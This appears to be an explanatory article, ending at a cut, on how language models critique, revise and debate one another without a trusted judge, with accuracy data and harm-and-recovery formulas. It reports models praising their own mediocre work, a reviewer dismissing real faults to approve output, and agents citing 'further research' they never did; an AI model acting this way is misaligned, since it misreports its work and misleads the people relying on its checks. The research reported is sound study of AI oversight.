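# Drift and failure to converge on the truth when language models critique and revise one another without a trusted judge

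## How models check one another, and what it means to converge on the truth

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Since about 2023, developers have built many systems in which one model's output goes to a second model, or back to the first, for criticism and revision. This may happen several times before a person reads the result. Developers expect each round to remove some errors, but a round can also add errors, so the last answer is not guaranteed to be better than the first.

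People build these systems mainly because human checking is scarce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, where AI can write code faster than colleagues can review it. Developers there who used AI to review code did not report less trouble keeping up. Some work is also too hard for the available people to judge. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* traces a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to that worry. In the proposal, two models argue opposite sides before a separate judge, an arrangement now called judged debate.

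Results from 2023 suggested that having models critique and revise answers was practical. The Self-Refine paper reported that a model produced better output by revising its own drafts than by writing a single draft, and Du and colleagues found that copies of a model answered more accurately after debating. Research then grew quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between models, of which 14 were from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025. The last search was in July 2025.

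### Agents, and why their answers vary

An agent, in the broad sense, is a language model with a role, an input and the ability to pass its output to other models or to tools. The role is usually no more than a paragraph of instructions, so the writer and the critic in one system are often the same model with different instructions. In 81.5% of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues examined, all the agents ran on one underlying model, though some of those studies also tried mixtures of models. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word more narrowly, for models that direct their own steps, and calls a fixed sequence of model calls a "workflow". The broad sense is more useful for studying how errors spread, since a model in a fixed sequence can pass on a mistake as easily as one that chooses what to do next.

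A language model may give different answers to the same question. At each step, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token, the output often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

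The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model chooses. Making the calculation independent of batch size made all 1,000 texts identical.

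Both birthplaces are correct, so the difference did no harm there. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) warns that such differences compound over the tokens and turns of a conversation. A loop of critique and revision is a long conversation, so a different word in the first draft can lead to a different critique and then a different revision.

### The loop and its common forms

In the basic loop, models draft a text, critique it, revise it in response, and repeat until they meet a stopping rule. They may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the agents agree, or when the text is barely changing by some measure. The loop is closed if all later inputs are the system's own earlier outputs, with no new evidence from outside. Running a web search or a program between rounds would open it.

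In **self-correction** one model does everything. It answers, receives its answer back with a request to find faults, and rewrites.

**Peer debate** uses several agents and no judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which it takes from Du and colleagues. Each agent first answers alone, with reasons. In the next round, each agent receives its own earlier answer and the others' answers, and is prompted to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. After a set number of such rounds (two in the paper's experiments), the most common answer becomes the final one. A majority vote uses less compute because it takes the most common of the agents' independent answers, with no exchange between them. It is the natural baseline for debate, because any benefit of the discussion itself has to show up as an improvement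 over the vote.

In the third form, a **generator with a reviewer**, one agent produces the work and another comments on it until the reviewer approves it or the rounds run out. Anthropic's guide recommends this form when the criteria are clear, and gives literary translation as an example. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of using such a pair for web design and software. Models tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate reviewer was also lenient, and in early runs it found real faults, then talked itself into dismissing them and approved the work. Still, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

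Papers define "debate" in different ways. Motger and colleagues exclude self-correction and one-way feedback, and they quote three founding papers that disagree about whether debaters must reach a common answer and whether a judge takes part. The group decides the answer in 52.3% of the designs they reviewed, and a judge decides in 39.1%. The judge is usually another language model, so having one does not guarantee a reliable check on the answer.

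### What makes a judge external and trusted

A trusted external judge is a source of verdicts outside the loop whose accuracy does not depend on what the models in the loop write. One example is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however well the proof is written. A test suite, which runs a piece of software and compares its behaviour with the required behaviour, also qualifies, but only for the behaviour it covers and only if the models did not write the tests to suit themselves. A sales figure qualifies too, because the money in a shop's till is the same whatever the agent managing the shop reports. A reliable person with access to the facts can also do the job, but such people are scarce.

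Another copy of the model, reading the same text, does not qualify as a trusted judge. Its training left it with the same gaps as the writer, so it will often miss the writer's mistakes. It also can judge only from the text the models have produced, and better wording can change its verdict even when the facts are the same. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) calls debate between agents with identical weights "self-critique with theatrics". This is a fair warning that the word "debate" can hide how similar the agents are, but it is probably too strong as a general rule, since varied instructions and random sampling do produce different arguments, and Eze did not test mixing different models.

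The word "judge" can mislead in the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes the instructions for a "strict consensus judge", a model that decides whether all the agents have given the same answer. It should ignore differences in abbreviation or spelling but count a different date or number as a different answer. If every agent gives the same wrong date, this judge should report consensus, because its task is only to compare the agents' answers with one another.

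A system can have new evidence or a trusted verdict without having both. The reviewer in Anthropic's software experiments opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it, which brought in evidence from outside the models' exchange. Its verdict was still a model's opinion, and the engineer later found bugs that the reviewer had missed. Most debates lack even this outside evidence, and only 6.0% of the designs in the review by Motger and colleagues let agents consult outside documents or databases.

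### Stability, agreement and truth

Strictly, a group of models has "converged" when the process stops changing, but people may also use the word to mean that the agents agreed or that the answer was right.

Eze's system for checking research claims shows what a measure of stability can and cannot detect. Its agents maintain a list of claims, each with a status such as "supported" or "contested" and a level of confidence. After each round the program computes

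change = *m* / max(*n*₁, *n*₂)

where *m* is the number of claims whose status changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the list before and after the round. The loop stops once the result falls below 0.10. With twelve claims and one change the value is about 0.083 and the loop stops; with ten claims and one change it is exactly 0.10 and the loop carries on. Claims that the agents add, drop or reword do not count towards *m*, so a heavily rewritten list could score zero, and Eze notes that a low value does not by itself establish stability. In 40 trial runs with a fairly small model, 36 showed no change at all after one round, because the system's requests for clarification had brought back no information. Yet 31 of the 40 stopped with more than 30% of their claims unresolved. The process had come to rest without finding much out.

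Agents agree when their outputs contain the same answer, which is different from no longer changing their answers. They can agree briefly before moving on to another answer, or settle permanently into two camps and never agree. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how often disagreeing agents became unanimous and how often the unanimous answer was correct. The experiments varied only what the instructions told the agents about their relations, such as how far to trust each other. Some of these instructions made consensus more frequent and less accurate.

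Experimenters can measure whether models converge on the truth by using questions with an answer key that the models never see. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three models from different companies, all released in 2025, through four rounds of debate on hard multiple-choice questions. Of the questions on which the models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. A system that acted whenever the models all agreed would have acted on every one of these wrong answers. Agreement among copies of a single model may be even less informative, because the extra copies may add little to one model's opinion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority view groups reached on disputed issues usually matched the view the underlying model gave on its own.

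Answers can also drift, meaning that they change from round to round without new evidence to explain the change. Drift can improve an answer, for example when an agent notices an arithmetic mistake, but a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell whether the answer got better or worse.

### Where a loop can end up

In this invented example, three agents, A, B and C, have to say what year a railway bridge opened. Workers laid its first stone in 1931 and trains first crossed it in 1934, so the right answer is 1934. The agents can read only one another's messages, so they can't check the date in an archive.

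The loop may **settle on the truth**. A answers 1934 and explains that construction started in 1931. B and C had both answered 1931, but they change their answers because the explanation matches other things they learned in training. For this to happen reliably, the correct reason has to be more persuasive than the mistake, even when only one agent gives it.

The loop may **settle on an error**. Perhaps a widely copied web page wrongly gives 1931 as the opening date, and all three agents learned from it. They agree in the first round, find nothing wrong when they critique one another's answers, and the loop stops at once. Running it again gives the same date. The loop can also reach 1931 more slowly, if A starts with 1934 but switches because the other two agents disagree.

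Or the loop may **settle on an answer that depends on chance**. Suppose each of the three agents independently has a 60% chance of first answering 1934, the correct year, and the group always adopts the initial majority answer. At least two agents start with 1934 with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. About 65% of runs then end on the correct answer and 35% on the error, even though the models and the question are the same. Each run looks settled, so the effect of chance is visible only across repeated runs. The discussion adds nothing here, because a majority vote on the first answers would be right just as often.

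Finally, the loop may **never settle**. Suppose each agent reads only one neighbour, as in the ring-shaped layouts that Motger and colleagues describe, and adopts that neighbour's answer, so that A copies B, B copies C, and C copies A. If A starts with 1934 and the others with 1931, the lone 1934 passes from agent to agent and returns to A every three rounds without end. Real agents do not copy so mechanically, but the case is useful because the majority answer is 1931 in every round even though every agent keeps changing its answer. A designer who watched only the vote would wrongly conclude that the group had converged.

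A photograph of the opening with a legible date would settle the matter in all these cases, if the system gave it priority over the agents' opinions. Without such evidence, the stopping rule determines what the user sees. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) lists ways that stopping can go wrong, including quick agreement on a wrong answer, slow drift towards one, permanent disagreement about a question with a clear answer, and a limit on rounds that cuts off a debate that would have converged. When the limit is reached, that debate looks the same as one that would never have converged. For debates that end without consensus, the system reports the agents' most confident votes so that a person can decide between them.

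## One model revising its own answer

Self-correction is the smallest closed loop, in which a single model writes both the answer and the revision. Each revision may fix a mistake or introduce an error where the answer was correct, and the relative frequency of these changes determines how accurate the answers eventually become.

### Early gains

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three separate prompts to have the same model write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it. The model had to identify particular words or steps in its feedback and propose a change. It repeated the feedback and revision at most four times, with its earlier drafts and feedback in view. Over seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average. In comparisons of GPT-4's dialogue replies, the revised version was preferred 74.6% of the time.

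The exception was mathematics, where the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points on school word problems. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the model usually had no criticism to act on. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let an agent attempt a task several times. After each failure the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and its most recent notes were added to the prompt for the next attempt. The paper reported gains of 22 points on household tasks in a text game, 20 on HotPotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and 11 on programming. On HotPotQA, however, a program checked each answer against the correct one between attempts, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. It therefore could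 not replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its score could not fall.

### Taking the correct answers away

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gains from self-correction came from using the answer key. The tests used HotPotQA, the school maths problems of GSM8K and the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the key, and in the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

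| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in accuracy became a loss. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller differences represent only a few answers, but all six differences are in the same direction. Accuracy also fell with three different wordings of the feedback request, tested on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2.

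The gain on CommonSenseQA shows how much a stopping signal alone can raise accuracy. Each question has five options, so an agent that learns its answer is wrong has four left. Two blind guesses among those four would correct half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured, so reflection may have contributed very little of the gain.

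They found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that all the words had to appear, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When the first prompt asked for all the words, a single draft reached 81.8%, and revising it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

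Huang and colleagues also tested whether several copies of a model would do better by debating. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that read one another's answers and debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, reached 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent responses did better, reaching 88.2%.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model has to find its mistake and then fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first faulty step, if any, in each. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the faults were.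 GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

In the second test, PaLM 2 was told where the mistake was. The model discarded the faulty step, wrote a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped beyond the benefit of another try.

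Even when given the true location of the error, the procedure spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right result. On the puzzle with swapped objects, it repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that at these rates a model that was right half the time would rise to 68.6%, while one that was right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. The stronger model would get worse because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose.

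In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had a simulated user challenge the answers of ten models without giving any evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. All ten were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy can still fall when most of the initial answers are right. GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy, then abandoned 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. It therefore lost about nine right answers per hundred questions and could gain at most three or four. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

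### Two rates and a fixed point

This arithmetic can be carried through many rounds. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a revision. The harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that the revision spoils, and the recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. After the revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

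*a*′ = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Accuracy stops moving when losses equal gains, that is when *ah* = (1 − *a*)*r*. Solving for *a* gives the fixed point

*a*\* = *r* / (*h* + *r*)

The starting accuracy does not appear in it. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the first equation gives *a*′ − *a*\* = (1 − *h* − *r*)(*a* − *a*\*), so each round multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor. After *t* rounds

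*a*ₜ = *a*\* + (1 − *h* − *r*)ᵗ (*a*₀ − *a*\*)

As long as the harm rate *h* and the recovery rate *r* add up to less than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the fixed point, whether it starts above or below it. A model that is right 95% of the time gains from revision only if its recovery rate is more than nineteen times its harm rate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five rounds of actual revision. They did this for some of the possible pairings of eight models and eight benchmarks, and the predictions matched closely. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and accuracy ended at the same level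 each time. When all the first answers were right, the model changed some of them to wrong ones.

If an outside check protects every right answer, *h* is zero and the fixed point is 100% for any recovery rate above zero. This held for the agents in *Reflexion* that retried only their failures, and Yang and colleagues reproduced it by freezing each answer once it was right. Asking "Are you sure?" had the opposite effect on Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from its first-answer level to a lower fixed point.

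*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) concludes from the same equation that a long enough loop will leave most answers right if the model is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, even though no single check is reliable. That is correct, but "most" only means more than half. If the recovery rate is twice the harm rate, the fixed point is 67%, so the loop improves accuracy on problems the model nearly always fails but seriously reduces it on problems the model usually solves.

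Changing the prompt tends to move both rates together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, an earlier paper that introduced the split between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. When they asked the GSM8K question again, the model spoiled 8.3% of right answers and repaired 44.9% of wrong ones. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 6.5% and 32.9%, and one that urged the model to look for errors raised them to 22.3% and 47.9%. With these rates, the formula gives fixed points of about 84%, 84% and 68%. The confident prompt made the model change its mind less often without improving the accuracy it would eventually reach. The critical prompt lowered that accuracy because it raised the repair rate by three points but the spoiling rate by fourteen.

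### Harm and recovery in 29 models

The largest set of measurements comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026), which tested 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model revised its answers once on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

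The changes in accuracy varied widely in size. Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one point, but the largest was 61 points, for Devstral 2, which fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is much worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the model must have either reversed many correct answers or produced output that the scoring program could not read, which counts as wrong. Some gains were also large, including 27.6 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause.

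Two of Zhang's results have the same recovery rate but move in opposite directions. The last row of the table is a projection from the formula, because Zhang measured only one revision.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (harm rate 19.1%) | 159 (harm rate 5.4%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (recovery rate 35.0%) | 122 (recovery rate 35.0%) |
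| Right after one revision | 567 (43.0%) | 2,884 (88.2%) |
| Projected fixed point | about 65% | about 87% |

If the rates stayed constant, the smaller model's accuracy would rise from 43% to about 55%, 60% and 63% over the next three rounds. The larger model's would fall slightly each round and settle near 87%. The smaller model changes almost one in five of its right answers to wrong ones, a far higher rate than the larger model, but it still improves because it has so many wrong answers to correct.

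At the larger model's fixed point, average accuracy is stable even though individual answers keep changing. In each round, about 4.7% of all answers would change from right to wrong and another 4.7% from wrong to right, or roughly 154 BoolQ questions each way. The answer to a user's question would therefore depend on the round in which the loop stopped.

Zhang records a suspiciously low first-answer accuracy of 21.7% on GSM8K for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared with the 91.9% that Yang and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The gap probably reflects how the models had to answer rather than their ability at arithmetic. One of the GSM8K runs that Zhang could check in detail allowed only 256 tokens for an answer, which is tight for a worked solution. In some of the 381 repairs, the model may therefore have finished a calculation on its second try that it had no room to complete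 on its first. However, Zhang could verify item-by-item records for only two of the GSM8K settings, and this was not one of them.

### When the rates are not constant

Some wrong answers are harder to correct than others, but the projections apply the same correction rate to all of them. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions. It lacks the knowledge to answer 40 of them, so it gets those wrong in every round. It gets half of the other 60 right at first, and in each round of revision it spoils 10% of the right answers in this group and corrects 50% of the wrong ones.

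The model starts with 30 right answers. The first revision spoils 3 of them and repairs 15 of the 70 wrong ones, so the harm rate is 10% and the recovery rate is 21.4%. From these rates the formula gives a fixed point of 68%, but the true limit is 50%, because the model never gets the 40 hopeless questions right and settles at 50 right answers on the other 60. The recovery rate falls to 15.5% in the second round because the first round repaired many of the fixable errors, so hopeless questions make up a larger share of those that remain.

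Mixed difficulty of this kind would make the 65% projected for Llama-3.1-8B too high. Each question would still have its own fixed point, but the average of these could not be calculated from the rates in a single round. Yang and colleagues found some evidence against this problem, since both rates for Llama 3 8B stayed nearly constant from round to round, but they showed the model only its latest answer. A loop such as *Self-Refine* keeps all the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt, so the input grows each round, and that alone could change the rates. *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two states to decide how many revisions to run, calls them a "deliberate coarse-grained abstraction".

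The first revision also produced most of the improvement in experiments with newer small models. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) trained a method for choosing where to interrupt a model's reasoning and redirect it, then ran up to three rounds on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When each new answer replaced the old one, the 4B model kept improving slightly after the first round, while the 8B model peaked in the second and slipped in the third. The formula predicts shrinking gains even with constant rates, so this result does not show whether the rates changed.

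### Training, gates and tasks that are easy to check

The early models may have revised poorly because nobody had trained them to do it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for good second attempts at problems with known answers. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, training reduced the share of answers that went from right to wrong from 15.8% to 1.4%, and increased the share of wrong answers that the model repaired from 9.5% to 14.5%. After training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers, since the model became only modestly better at repairing errors.

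Yang and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with ordinary fine-tuning. Each training example contained a question and a right or wrong first answer, and the model learned to produce the right final answer in both cases. It got better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, which prompting had not achieved. These methods use trusted verdicts during training but not while the loop runs, so it is important whether what the model learned carries over to new kinds of problems. In one encouraging result, a model trained with SCoRe on one set of programming tasks gained 12.2 points from revision on another.

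Another remedy is to predict when a revision will help, without changing the model itself. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the required format. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with a gate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's gain came almost entirely from revising, and the gate added 0.6 points. On Corr2Cause, the gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on data separate from its training data. Gates also require questions whose correct answers are known before the model starts revising.

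Some questions contain everything needed to check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAT problems, in which the solver has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. A correct assignment can be very hard to find, but checking one is easy. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. The models became reliable critics without new evidence because the formula in the question was enough to expose a wrong answer.

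In this study, revision helped on every benchmark when results were pooled over the five models, in contrast to the results of 2023. On BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the gains were larger for problem types that two language models had rated as easy to verify. They were negligible or negative for types such as film recommendation that scored low on both verifiability and reasoning. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

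Haiku's results on the multiple-choice part of BBEH come close to the stability that the formula describes, in which accuracy holds steady while individual answers keep changing. Accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, but 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

There is less evidence on the strongest reasoning models, partly because they already check and revise in the long reasoning they write before answering. *AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, compared models' initial and final answers. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of its 101 right answers to wrong ones, a gain of 8.4 points, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash gained almost nothing. Stav and colleagues found only small improvements for Google's Pro models outside SAT. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved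 from 34.2% to 35.4%, changing 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

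## Copies of a model debating a question with a right answer

A model that revises alone sees only its own answer, while a model in a peer debate also sees other copies' answers to the same question. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but it is harder to work out which.

### The original experiments

Du, Li and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for peer debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, with experiments first published in 2023. Three copies of ChatGPT debated each question for two rounds, and if they still disagreed, the majority answer became the final answer.

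Accuracy on sums of six two-digit numbers was 67.0% for a single answer, 75.0% for a majority vote without discussion, and 81.8% after debate. The corresponding scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and 63.9%, 67.0% and 71.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. About half of each gain from debate therefore came from having several answers to choose from. The rest is less certain, because debate beat the vote by four points on GSM8K and each score had a margin of error nearly that large. On the sums, the 2023 version of the paper reported only 69.0% for the vote, which made debate's lead look almost twice as large as it does in the later version.

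In some debates, the agents reached a correct answer that none of them had given at first and that a vote would therefore have missed. For example, three agents asked to compute 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 first answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's working, all three gave the correct answer, 160.

Du and colleagues also found the agents rather agreeable. In one example, two copies disagreed about whether a computer scientist was born in Spain or Cuba. Both settled on Cuba, the right answer, and attributed this to "further research", although neither could look anything up. Du and colleagues warn that agents debating uncertain facts converge on one answer, which may be wrong. When prompts made agents hold on to their own solutions for longer, the agents agreed more slowly and gave better final answers.

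### A vote without the debate

Motger and colleagues found that 46.4% of debate designs settle the outcome by majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting by taking one vote on the agents' first answers and another after two, three or five rounds of debate.

The experiments used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, maths word problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning (two benchmarks) and predicting which of two replies people preferred. In the main setup, each copy read the others' full responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The rows for two individual benchmarks and for the remaining five break down the Qwen average.

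| | One agent | Vote, no debate | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all seven | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, other five | 67.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama, all seven | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

The vote won on average for both models, although it needed only five responses per question and a two-round debate needed fifteen. For Qwen, however, the whole difference came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate did about a point better than the vote, and five rounds did slightly worse. For Llama, the vote's advantage was more widespread, and it beat two rounds of debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

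Huang and colleagues had already found that a vote beat debate when both used the same number of responses. The original experiments may have favoured debate partly because the scoring program looked for the final answer in the wrong place and marked some correct responses wrong. Using the original extraction method on GSM8K, Choi and colleagues measured 75.3% for debate and 67.0% for the vote. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

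The scores for debate and the vote were closer with larger models. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the benchmarks, they never differed by more than 1.7 points, and the vote scored at least as high as debate on three. Giving the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor or psychologist, put debate ahead by one to two points on medical questions. But on GSM8K, agents with roles such as mathematician and lawyer scored 13 points lower after two rounds of debate than in their first vote.

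Voting helps when the right answer is the one the model gives most often, but it can hurt when a wrong answer is more common. If each of five independent agents is right with probability 0.6 and all the wrong ones give the same answer, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of agents grows, provided that the right answer leads, but their general bound is of little use for small groups. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, it guarantees nothing until there are more than 100 agents.

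### Beliefs as counts

To explain why debate added so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong ones. These numbers stand for what the model absorbed in training, and they need not be whole. The agent's belief in the right answer is its share of the total, 6/10 = 0.6, and the agent gives the right answer with that probability. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of shares, and then draws its answer from them. Averaged over both draws, the chance is still 0.6.)

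In each round, all five agents give an answer. Every agent then reads the five answers, including its own, and adds one to the tally of each answer it reads. If three of the five are right, the belief goes from 6/10 to 9/15, which is still 0.6. If all five are right, it rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if none are, it falls to 6/15, or 0.4. The agents draw their answers from the same beliefs they then update, so on average 5 × 0.6 = 3 of them are right and the rises and falls balance.

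The same calculation works for any numbers. Let *S* be the total of an agent's tallies, *p* its belief in the right answer and *n* the number of answers it reads. Its tally for the right answer is *pS*, and it expects to read *np* right answers, so

expected new belief = (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, so it may rise or fall in any particular debate, but its expected change is zero.

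The term *np* is correct only if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds in every round for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same tallies and add the same answers. It may fail for agents in a ring, because each reads different neighbours and their beliefs can differ after one round. If the agents are different models, a weaker one should improve on average by reading stronger ones, and a stronger one should get worse by reading weaker ones. The group's pooled belief still has no expected gain if every agent reads all the others and all the agents' tallies have the same total.

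### Where a single debate settles

A martingale can converge without converging on the truth. In a simplified debate, for example, agents speak one at a time and add their answers to a shared record, which starts with three right answers and two copies of the same wrong answer. Each speaker picks an entry at random and repeats it. This process is Pólya's urn, and Choi and colleagues note that their theorem is closely related to it.

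The first speaker gives the right answer with probability 0.6, which raises that answer's share of the record from 3/5 to 4/6. Otherwise the share falls to 3/6. The expected share is therefore 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before the first speaker's turn. Each later speaker also leaves the expected share unchanged.

As the record grows, each new entry matters less. Once it has 100 entries, one more answer can't move the share by even one percentage point, so the share settles down. The level at which it settles is random, with a distribution called Beta(3,2), whose density at a share *x* is 12*x*²(1 − *x*). The average of this distribution is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2. The probability of settling below one half is

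4 × (1/2)³ − 3 × (1/2)⁴ = 5/16

In about 31% of debates, the wrong answer starts in the minority and gains a lasting majority without any copy presenting evidence for it. Early speakers strongly influence the result, while late speakers have almost no effect.

### Steady average accuracy and a worse vote

The theorem is about the average agent's accuracy, but the table above shows the accuracy of the group's vote. Discussion makes the agents' errors less independent, so the vote can get worse even when the average agent stays equally accurate.

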